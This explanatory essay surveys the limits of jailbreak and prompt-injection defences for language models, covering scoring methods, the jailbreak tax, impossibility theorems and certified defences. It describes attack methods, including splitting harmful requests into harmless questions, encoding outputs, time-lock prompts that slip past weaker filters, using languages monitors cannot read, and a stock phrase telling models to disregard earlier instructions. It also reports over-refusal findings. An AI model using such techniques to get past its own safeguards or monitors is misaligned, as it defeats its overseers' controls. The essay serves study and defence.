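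The margin makes the exact position of the line matter less, but it doesn't define harm any more precisely, and it also catches harmless questions from honest users. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the system passed him to a weaker model when he asked how sake is fermented. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

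That is real progress in specifying a domain, but mostly in the easy cases. Users can now ask about their lab results or their biology homework. Fable still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't use it for research. Anthropic plans to serve them through access programmes that check who they are, since the text of a request doesn't provide that information.

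Gleave thinks a wide margin can work in biology but not in hacking. Writing a rootkit, which hides an intruder inside an operating system, is similar to writing an ordinary printer driver, and AI developers earn much of their money from programming tools. Gleave's claim about hacking is probably too strong, since Anthropic did widen that margin for Fable 5. But the classifier it added in June flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and a company less confident in its product might not have accepted that.

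### Harmless questions with a harmful sum

Rando and colleagues discuss an argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because an image classifier must be able to give every label in the right circumstances, while a chatbot must only avoid ever giving instructions for making explosives. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can use decomposition, which means dividing a harmful request into questions that are each harmless.

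For example, suppose a payroll database will report average salaries but never an individual's. Someone asks for the average salary of a team of 20, which is $50,000, and then for the average without the team's manager, which is $49,000. Neither answer alone reveals anyone's pay, but together they reveal the manager's salary: 20 × $50,000 − 19 × $49,000 = $69,000. A filter that examined each question separately would have no basis for blocking either one.

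A program stays inside its buffer if every individual write does, so a programmer can check memory safety one write at a time. Checking a model's answers one at a time doesn't show that they are harmless together, because a dangerous project may consist largely of ordinary questions about chemistry, equipment and suppliers. A developer who blocked all of those questions would also block information found in textbooks.

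A provider can look for the pattern across a whole conversation or account instead. This helps, but the attacker can spread the questions across several accounts or companies so that no single provider sees the full set. Decomposition also requires the attacker to know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, so it helps an expert who wants to save time more than a novice who needs the model to plan the project. A developer who tests only complete harmful requests will not measure how much decomposition helps either of them.

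### How the scoring rule changes the result

An attack success rate depends on what the tester counts as success. Early studies searched responses for stock phrases such as "sorry" and counted a response without them as a jailbreak. This method can miss real jailbreaks, because a model may refuse in its first paragraph and comply in its second, as Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTRESS*. It can also count harmless responses as jailbreaks, because a model may sound cooperative without revealing anything dangerous. Gleave says that OpenAI now trains its models to respond this way, using a method called safe completions. Asked how to build explosives, such a model might offer a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and some safety advice.

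The rule for counting a jailbreak as successful can change the reported success rate. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 jailbreak prompts and gets 900 responses that aren't refusals. Of these, 300 are safe completions and 600 attempt the harmful task, but only 420 of the attempts are correct. The success rate is 90%, 60% or 42%, depending on whether the tester counts non-refusals, attempts or correct answers. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report rates of 90% and 42% for the same model.

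Most researchers now ask another language model to judge the responses. Rando and colleagues identify three problems with this. The judge is less reliable than a person, and even a person needs special training to tell whether a bomb design would work. An attack may fool the judge as well as the model, so that the judge marks a harmful answer as harmless. And a defence may resemble the judge. In the extreme case, a developer uses the same judge as an output filter and blocks everything it considers unsafe. The defence is then guaranteed a perfect score, even if the filter and the judge miss the same dangerous answers.

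Testers can reduce the first problem by giving the judge less to decide. Knight and colleagues had experts write four to seven yes-or-no questions for each of 500 adversarial prompts, asking whether a response contained specific content that would be useful to a criminal or terrorist. A panel of language models then answered the questions. Each prompt also had a harmless counterpart, to catch models that were safe only because they refused too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of 14 out of 100 and an over-refusal score of 22, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 for risk and 1 for over-refusal. Both models are long out of date, but they show that a ranking by risk alone would have hidden how much more often Claude refused harmless prompts. The benchmark leaves out offensive hacking. Knight and colleagues explain that some areas had no objective threshold of risk, or had legitimate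 and harmful uses that they couldn't separate.

### The jailbreak tax

An accurate judge would also need to know whether a jailbroken model is as capable as it was before. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without needing an expert in bombs. They took harmless questions with known answers, including 1,000 school mathematics problems, and made models refuse them, either by fine-tuning or with a system prompt. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is

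(original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

where the jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered. A tax of zero means that the attacker gets the full ability of the original model.

The tax varied widely between attacks, with accuracy falling by 92% in the worst case. One attack, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the school problems by up to 91%, from 94% to about 8%. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing lowered accuracy little or not at all, as did filling the prompt with examples of compliance. Attacks that got past refusals equally often could have very different taxes, so a conventional success rate did not show how useful the answers were.

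To test refusals that a developer had trained into a model, the researchers reworded school problems to be about bombs or poison instead of apples. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of these. Some attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. The researchers measured this drop against accuracy on problems about unicorns and magic potions, which ruled out strange wording alone as the cause.

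Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger Llama models lost less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found otherwise for Anthropic's models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy across 28 jailbreaks and five sets of biology questions, while Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. The strongest attack in the study reduced Opus's accuracy by about 2%.

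The two studies used different attacks, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would, which lowers the measured loss. Their result is limited because all the models came from one company, the questions were harmless stand-ins, and most of the jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. In a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent on a longer task, the average loss was 40%. So the tax may still hinder someone who wants a whole project done, but a developer can't rely on it for protection when a capable model is only answering questions.

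Whether a jailbreak occurred can also depend on definitions. When a hacker published what looked like sensitive answers from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the answers did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems.

### Spam filters and narrow domains

One objection is that other security fields manage without exact definitions, as when email providers filter spam and banks block fraud. Rando and colleagues even count spam among the well-defined problems of early machine-learning security, because the attacker simply wants a junk message labelled as safe.

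Spam is easy to define mainly because the recipient can label it. Banks learn of many frauds when customers dispute payments. Email providers and banks are therefore corrected constantly, and their mistakes usually do little harm, since a missed junk email wastes a few seconds and a bank can usually refund a stolen payment. A model provider may never learn whether an answer about pathogens helped an attacker, or might find out only when an epidemic starts. The comparison with spam therefore works well for insults and small scams, where a filter that stops most attempts prevents most of the harm. It is weakest for mass-casualty weapons, where developers most want a guarantee.

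A more promising approach is to choose a narrower target. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that academic researchers study problems such as stopping a model from using slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harm in general. They also propose training a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a particular hidden input. An attack succeeds if the key appears in the output, and the researchers know in advance that a successful input exists. This would allow fair comparisons between attacks without a judge.

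But a defence that works on a narrow problem may not work on a broader one. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that image defences which resisted small pixel changes could fail when someone altered the colours or the weather in the picture. People also discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models of 2024, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed.

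Biology is the best example of a narrow domain in commercial use. Gleave says that it has a cleaner boundary than chemistry, partly because biosecurity specialists have sorted biological topics into tiers of risk. In chemistry, the names of the weapons appear in international treaties, and the sensitive part is how to manufacture them, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industry. The results fit this. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in other domains but not in biology. The UK AI Security Institute did break one model's biology safeguards, but Davies reported that this took far longer than breaking its safeguards for other harmful requests. However, developers also started on biology first and spent the most effort there, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the clearer boundary and how much to the extra work.

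A precise definition also doesn't guarantee success. The CIFAR-10 problem is as well specified as any in machine learning, and it is still unsolved. Language models also remain vulnerable when the user's purpose is explicit. FAR.AI's tests included questions that stated a malicious intent, which removes most of the doubt about dual use. The models refused practically all of these questions without a jailbreak, but jailbreaks worked almost as well on them as on questions that hid the intent. The vagueness of "harm" makes it harder to prove that a model is safe, but it doesn't explain why jailbroken models help users who say they intend to kill.

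For now, developers can define parts of the problem. FAR.AI's minimum standard lists known attack techniques and requires that no readily found combination of them works reliably. Timm and colleagues say this is much simpler than defining how robust a model ought to be, and they don't claim that a model that meets the standard is secure. Prompt injection allows a stricter approach when the attacker wants an AI agent to do something specific. A program can check whether the agent sent an email to an address its user never approved almost as easily as it can check whether software wrote outside a buffer. It is harder to check whether a hidden instruction has slanted the agent's summary of a report.

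## What has been proved about the limits of jailbreak defences?

Even with an exact definition of harmful output, a developer would still have to enforce it. Since 2023, researchers have proved several theorems about whether any defence could do so, and most of the results are negative. Every theorem depends on assumptions, some of which do not hold for commercial chatbots, although people often cite the results as proof that jailbreaks will always exist.

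### Rare behaviours and long prompts

Safety training makes harmful answers rare without removing the ability to produce them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether rarity is enough. They describe a model as a mixture of two text generators, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P(text) = α × P_bad(text) + (1 − α) × P_good(text)

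Here α is the weight of the bad generator before anyone has typed a prompt. A prompt shifts the weights in the way that evidence shifts a belief under Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds that the model continues like the bad generator are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P_bad(s) / P_good(s)]

Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is 150 times more likely to come from the bad generator than from the good one. The odds are still about 44 to 1 against bad behaviour after two such sentences, but they become 3.4 to 1 in favour after three and about 500 to 1 in favour after four.

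The theorem generalises this example. Score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the bad generator's average score stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. Assume also that each sentence it writes favours it over the good generator by more than β on average, measured as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Then some prompt with a length of

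(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε. In the example β is about 5, so with ε = 0.01 the formula gives four sentences. Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences, because α appears inside a logarithm. The proof has the attacker take the prompt from the bad generator's own output. Evidence for that generator then grows with every sentence, while its initial disadvantage stays fixed.

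Common precautions force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't stop the attack. If the developer generates 100 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the bound on the prompt's length grows by log(100)/β, or about one more sentence. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour also forces the attacker to write more, in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for the good generator, and the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them too.

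Wolf and colleagues tried the method on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable, as a stand-in for the bad generator, and fed its writing to the original. The original turned disagreeable after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted, and a standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They estimated that β was five times larger for the safety-trained model than for its pretrained version. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive, and so easier to trigger.

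The proof assumes that the bad generator stays bad whatever the prompt, and that its sentences keep providing evidence. A model that had learned to refuse whenever it saw such sentences might contain no such generator. People often leave out these conditions and summarise the theorem as showing that a prompt can bring out any behaviour with a nonzero probability. Nobody can extract the two generators from a real model to check whether the conditions hold, so the experiment used a stand-in. Disagreeableness is also much easier to bring out than a correct answer about weapons. The theorem covers only the model itself, so a classifier could still block the prompt. It also doesn't apply if α is zero, which is what developers aim for when they remove dangerous material from the training data.

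### Judging an output by its meaning

A filter on the model's answers doesn't depend on how rare bad behaviour is. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) showed that such a filter has a different limit when the answers are computer programs and the rule is about what they do.

No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would delete the user's files. If a checker could do this, it could also be used to determine whether any program M eventually finishes. We could write a new program that first simulates M, without letting it touch any files, and then deletes everything. The new program would delete the user's files exactly when M finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether every program finishes. A problem that no algorithm can solve in every case is called undecidable. Rice's theorem extends the argument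 to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so whether a program is malware is also undecidable.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when the paper appeared in November 2026. Watching a program run can prove that it breaks such a rule, but can't prove the safety of every safe program.

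In the same month, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proved exactly when a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. Assuming that the model could produce any finite string, such a filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output is forbidden. If no algorithm can, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

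| What the rule forbids | Does a perfect filter exist? |
|---|---|
| Text containing any of a list of phrases | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic | No |
| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | No |
| Programs that perform a harmful action within a fixed number of steps | Yes, by running them for that long |
| Instructions that would lead a perfectly obedient reader with unlimited time to do harm | No |
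| Anything at all, if outputs have a maximum length | Yes, in principle |

The last row covers every real chatbot. A maximum length makes the number of possible outputs finite, so a filter could in principle look up the correct verdict for each one. But even outputs of 20 tokens are far too numerous to list. Undecidability therefore doesn't strictly apply to deployed systems, though enforcement can still be impractical. Pérez-Acle proved a related result for programs with a time limit. The limit makes every rule checkable, but a checker that is always right must take about as long on some programs as running them to the limit.

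These results also fit code better than prose. The obedient reader in the table carries out every instruction exactly and never runs out of time or memory. Amer and colleagues state that their result is not a theorem about persuading people. A filter for chemistry answers has to handle vague definitions and missing context, and Turing's argument has little bearing on either problem.

Glukhov and colleagues proved a second result that does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user describes, and that the user may know how to decode it. Any harmless text could then be a harmful text in coded form. A filter that checks only the finished output can't determine whether the user will decode it, so it would have to block every output to be certain of stopping every harmful message.

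In practice, a filter can usually read the prompt too, including any request to use a code. An attacker also can't easily choose a code that makes an answer they don't yet know look like ordinary prose. Simple codes produce text that looks scrambled, and a provider can refuse to send such text, though this also blocks users who have a legitimate reason to want it. The theorem is most relevant to a provider that lets its model run code and whose filter examines outputs without the prompt.

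### Filters weaker than the model

Providers usually make filters smaller and faster than the model to save money. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this difference in computing power can let some harmful prompts past any such filter. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. Using more computers does not speed this up, because each step needs the result of the one before.

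Ronald Rivest and two co-authors proposed the best-known puzzle in 1996. The solver starts with a number r, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this t times. The puzzle's maker chose n as the product of two primes, and knowing those primes gives the maker a shortcut. In a small example, n = 77 (7 × 11), r = 2 and t = 10. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. When n has hundreds of digits and t is in the billions, the maker still needs only a moment, while everyone else has to do all the squarings.

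The proof begins with a program that writes varied, innocent prompts, choosing its words with random numbers. An attacker runs the same program but replaces the random numbers with an encrypted harmful request and a puzzle whose solution is the key. Good encryption looks random, so the resulting prompt looks innocent. The model in the proof recovers the hidden numbers, solves the puzzle and answers the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. If a fast filter could tell them apart, it could also be used to break the puzzle, so the proof is a reduction of the kind cryptographers use for ciphers.

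The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message, and that the filter must let most innocent prompts through. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights while in use. Under these assumptions, there is a model that no such filter can protect.

The theorem proves only that such a model exists, which is an important limitation. The model in the proof looks for hidden messages in the word choices of its prompts, and no ordinary chatbot has learned to do that. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but reply that flaws that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025)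 reports that researchers inspired by the theorem got past the filters of several commercial chatbots with a much simpler disguise that the models could undo but the filters could not.

That experiment is better evidence about current products than the theorem is. The UK AI Security Institute exploited the same gap by attacking in languages that a model can interpret but its monitor cannot. Greg Gluch, one of the paper's authors, told Quanta Magazine that the result gives "a resounding no" to aligning models externally without understanding how they work inside. The theorem rules out any prompt-filtering method guaranteed to work for every model, but it doesn't show that a particular filter on a particular chatbot has a hole, or how long an attacker would need to find one.

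The theorem does not rule out some defences already in use. A probe on the model's internal activity has access that the theorem's filter lacks, and can use the model's own decoding. A filter on outputs may recognise a plainly harmful answer even if the prompt looked innocent. Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. But in that proof, an answer is harmful because it contains a hidden message that no efficient program can detect. That fits an untrustworthy AI whose business plan does hidden damage better than it fits a jailbroken chatbot that writes readable instructions for a weapon.

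Other versions of the prompt theorem assume that the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one. No efficient filter can then catch the harmful prompts, however much more computing power it has than the model. This could matter if someone built a backdoor into a model, but it is a different problem from jailbreaking. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. It assumes that the hidden message can survive the rewriting, as a good watermark survives editing.

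The 1996 puzzle uses the same kind of numbers as RSA, so a fast way to factor them would let a filter take the shortcut. Cryptographers have since built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, so the general result could still apply even if RSA were broken.

### Claims about all guardrails

In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

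The proof considers statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the policy forbids. There are finitely many programs of at most n bits and infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for most forbidden prompts. Suppose a checker could prove it for some x. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs, stop at the first success and print that x. Storing n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n the search program is shorter than n bits. But it outputs x, which contradicts the proved statement. The checker therefore cannot prove any such statement once n is large enough.

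This argument is sound, but the unprovable statement is about how short a program can produce the prompt, whereas a guardrail has to detect whether the prompt is harmful. For example, a policy might forbid every prompt containing the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the proof applies, yet a simple word search enforces the policy perfectly. The theorem therefore doesn't support NIST's conclusion. NIST's practical advice is still reasonable without it. It recommends searching for new attacks and fixing them until finding another takes more resources than attackers have.

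*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can't leave safe prompts unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites, and make every output safe all at once. Suppose a line of prompts has a danger score that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as safe. A wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged won't alter those scoring 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. If it also gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, and that prompt is not safe. Where the danger score rises steeply enough past 0.5, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe after rewriting.

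A computer has checked the proof in the language Lean, so the mathematics is correct, but the main theorem covers little. Prompts consist of separate tokens and do not form a smooth line. The theorem also assumes that similar prompts get similar rewrites, so it does not apply to a filter that passes one prompt and refuses a very similar one. Bhatt and colleagues list safety training, yes-or-no classifiers, output filters and human review among the defences the theorem does not rule out. That list includes most of what protects a leading commercial model.

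### Randomised smoothing

Some theorems help defenders by proving that no attack up to a certain size can work. The best-known example for images is randomised smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analysed. This method turns any classifier f into a new classifier, g. To label a picture x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each, and returns the most common label. The noise in each colour value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

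Suppose f gives the winning label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no change to the picture smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter g's answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

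The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. With two labels, the classifier most favourable to the attacker divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Even with that classifier, the original label still has a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) after a change of size d, where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. For a change of 0.4 in the example, this is Φ(0.48), or 68%, so the original label is still the more likely one. At 0.64 the probability falls to 50% and the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

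The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including ones that nobody has invented. It makes no assumptions about f, so it works for very large networks. Computers can only estimate p_A by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence, and each prediction takes many runs of the network. The method also reduces accuracy. The table gives results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

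| Radius | Accuracy guaranteed within the radius | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. A typical ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker spread a change of size 0.64 evenly over all of them, each would move by less than half a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The 8/255 limit in the CIFAR-10 test allows changes of total size up to 1.74, so a radius of 0.64 would not cover every change that test allows.

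### Certified defences for text

Smoothing doesn't carry over directly to language, because there is no way to add a little noise to a word. Researchers have instead tried deleting, hiding or misspelling parts of the prompt.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a defence called erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). For attacks that add a nonsense suffix, the program removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a limit such as 20, and runs a filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the program blocks the prompt. When an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The program is therefore guaranteed to block the altered prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original.

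With Llama 2 as the filter, the program was guaranteed to catch 92% of a set of harmful requests, and it correctly passed 97% of harmless ones. The 92% is the filter's accuracy on harmful requests that nobody has tried to disguise. The guarantee doesn't cover a request that the attacker has translated or turned into a story, because erasing tokens can't recover the original. The number of versions to check also grows very quickly if the attacker can add tokens anywhere in the prompt. The program checks 21 versions to protect against a suffix of up to 20 tokens, but about 2.4 million to protect against five tokens scattered through a 50-token prompt.

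*SmoothLLM* (2023) makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses. If each copy independently has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, at least half of ten copies will do so 99.4% of the time. This guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. In its tests, attack success fell gradually as more characters changed. It proposes a weaker guarantee that allows for some attacks still succeeding. A jailbreak written as a persuasive story can still work with a few spelling mistakes, so even the weaker guarantee is most useful against attacks that rely on fragile strings of nonsense.

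*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adds a step that repairs the disrupted prompt to keep the answers useful, and offers an analysis meant to apply to smoothing defences in general. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide most of the user's tokens at random, classify what remains as safe or harmful, repeat this many times, and take a vote. They also fine-tune the model to judge prompts with missing words. In their tests on Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

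The proven guarantee is much smaller than those results suggest. Suppose a harmful prompt has 100 tokens, each vote is based on a sample of 20 of them, and 95% of the votes are "harmful". If an attacker changes two tokens, about 64% of the samples contain neither, so at most 36% of the votes can change. At least 59% will still be "harmful", which is a majority, so the verdict stays the same. If the attacker changes three tokens, as many as 49% of the votes could change, leaving only 46% "harmful", so the guarantee covers at most two changed tokens.

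The condition that Cheng and colleagues publish is more generous, and it appears to be wrong. If P is the share of samples without any changed tokens, they require

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P

In the example, this would certify 12 changed tokens. But with 12 tokens changed, only about 6% of samples would be free of the attacker's changes, so the attacker could influence 94% of the votes. The right-hand side should be 2 − 2P, which gives two tokens, the same answer as counting the votes.

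All these certificates measure an attack by how many characters or tokens it adds or changes. But a jailbreak can replace every word of a request and keep its meaning. Nobody has a measure of distance under which such a rewrite is small and that still supports a useful proof.

### The comparison with virus scanners

A natural objection to the negative theorems is that a defence can be useful without being perfect. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved a similar result, that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is a virus. Virus scanners remained useful, because a scanner that catches most of the viruses in circulation prevents a great deal of damage.

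The objection is right about usefulness. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that hard cases were rare and came mainly from programs built to defeat the checker. Amer and colleagues proved a stronger result, that for any rule and any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. The filter stores the correct verdicts for a large enough set of common outputs and blocks everything else. The proof gives no general way of finding those verdicts, but it shows that undecidability alone doesn't force a filter to make frequent mistakes.

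Attackers, however, don't follow a fixed pattern of use. Amer and colleagues point out that the expected loss per use is at least

(share of uses by attackers) × (attacker's chance of success) × (loss from a success)

If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time and causes $10 million of damage with each success, the expected loss is $10 per use, even if the filter almost never errs on ordinary traffic. Occasional misses matter little when each does limited damage, as with spam filters, but they matter much more when the attacker wants a mass-casualty weapon.

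Glukhov and colleagues use malware detection to make the opposite point, that programs are hard to judge in practice when the people who write them are trying to avoid detection. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where engineers expect detectors to miss things and supplement them with access controls and user monitoring. Amer and colleagues draw a related lesson for regulators. It may be impossible to guarantee, by inspecting outputs, that a system never produces a certain kind of meaning, so rules should specify an acceptable error rate for a given use and attacker.

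## How does software security cope with flaws, and which of its methods carry over?

Ordinary software is also insecure. Williams-King and colleagues cite an estimate of 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of professional code. NASA got one 400,000-line program down to about four bugs, or 0.01 per thousand lines, where ordinary developers might have left 6,000 to 20,000. It spent about $30 million a year on this, or $75 per line each year, which few companies would pay.

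Only some bugs are security flaws, but one such flaw may be enough for an attacker. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks in Firefox, one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight.

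Software companies, like AI developers, sell products with weaknesses they don't know about, but they are in a much better position than AI developers once somebody finds one.

### Tracing and repairing a flaw

One of the flaws on Anthropic's list is in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files. The public record places it at line 5957 of xmlparse.c, where certain deeply nested input makes the program write past the end of a block of memory. A programmer can read the code around that line, find the missing check and add it. A correct check stops every input that would have triggered the overflow, including those nobody has tried. The programmer then adds the input that exposed the flaw to the project's regression tests, which run after every later edit and fail if the flaw comes back.

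A jailbreak can't be traced to one faulty line of code. The closest known equivalent is the refusal direction, but it affects refusals of every kind, so it can't be the location of one mistake. The developer usually responds by training on more examples, which shifts billions of weights, and nobody can read the new weights to see which other prompts now get a different answer. Developers can keep old jailbreaks as regression tests, but passing them is weak evidence that the jailbreaks no longer work. Models choose their words partly at random, so a test of 20 attempts would miss a jailbreak that still works 1% of the time in 82% of cases (0.99²⁰). Even a thorough test covers only that prompt and perhaps very similar ones.

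Software also tends to get safer when people leave it alone. Google estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code has between three and seven times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, because people have had time to find the flaws and have stopped adding new ones. Retraining an AI model can undo earlier gains. For example, simple persuasion worked more often on Claude Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. Separate classifiers are easier to maintain because a developer can replace one without changing the model, but they are also neural networks and are no easier to interpret.

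The software flaws most like jailbreaks are logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule that its programmers had in mind but never wrote down. For example, an online shop might accept an order for minus one television and pay the customer for it. The program doesn't crash, so the usual automated detectors miss the bug. A jailbroken model doesn't crash either, and it writes fluent text as usual. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to look for logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. Once someone notices the shop's bug, the programmer can write the missing rule in a few characters (quantity ≥ 1), but nobody can write "not harmful" that way.

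### SQL injection and the missing boundary

Programmers can sometimes remove a whole vulnerability class, meaning every flaw with the same underlying cause. SQL injection is the standard example. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases, and a careless programmer builds a command by joining pieces of text:

"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"

The database receives one string and must parse which parts are commands. If the customer's "name" contains a quotation mark, the database treats it as the end of the name and reads whatever follows as part of the command. Filtering out suspicious names helps a little, but attackers find spellings that the filter misses.

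A parameterised query avoids the problem by sending the two parts separately:

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?

The database first analyses this command with the question mark in place and determines what the command will do. It then receives the name and compares it with the entries in the customer column. Because it has already finished looking for commands, it treats any text in the name as part of the name, so the programmer doesn't need to know what attacks look like.

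According to David C, SQL injection is nearly 30 years old and peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of data leaks for safer defaults to become normal. It still occurs. Anthropic's public records include three SQL injection flaws that Claude found. One was a critical flaw in the publishing platform Ghost that let people without an account read the database. Another involved a column name. Parameters can stand in for values but not for column names, so programmers have to protect column names in some other way.

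David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, despite their apparent similarity, because the comparison leads web developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had made the comparison two years before David C's article, suggesting that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

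A database has one procedure for carrying out commands and another for storing and comparing data, so engineers can make sure that a value never reaches the first. A language model has only one procedure. It takes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as a single sequence of tokens and computes

p(next token | all the tokens so far)

Developers can put markers around the web page and train the model to ignore commands between them. But the markers are also tokens, and the model has only a learned tendency to ignore the marked commands, which other tokens can outweigh. This tendency was once weak. Williams-King and colleagues report that from September 2022 to July 2024, users could override the system prompts of OpenAI's best models with a stock phrase telling the models to disregard their earlier instructions.

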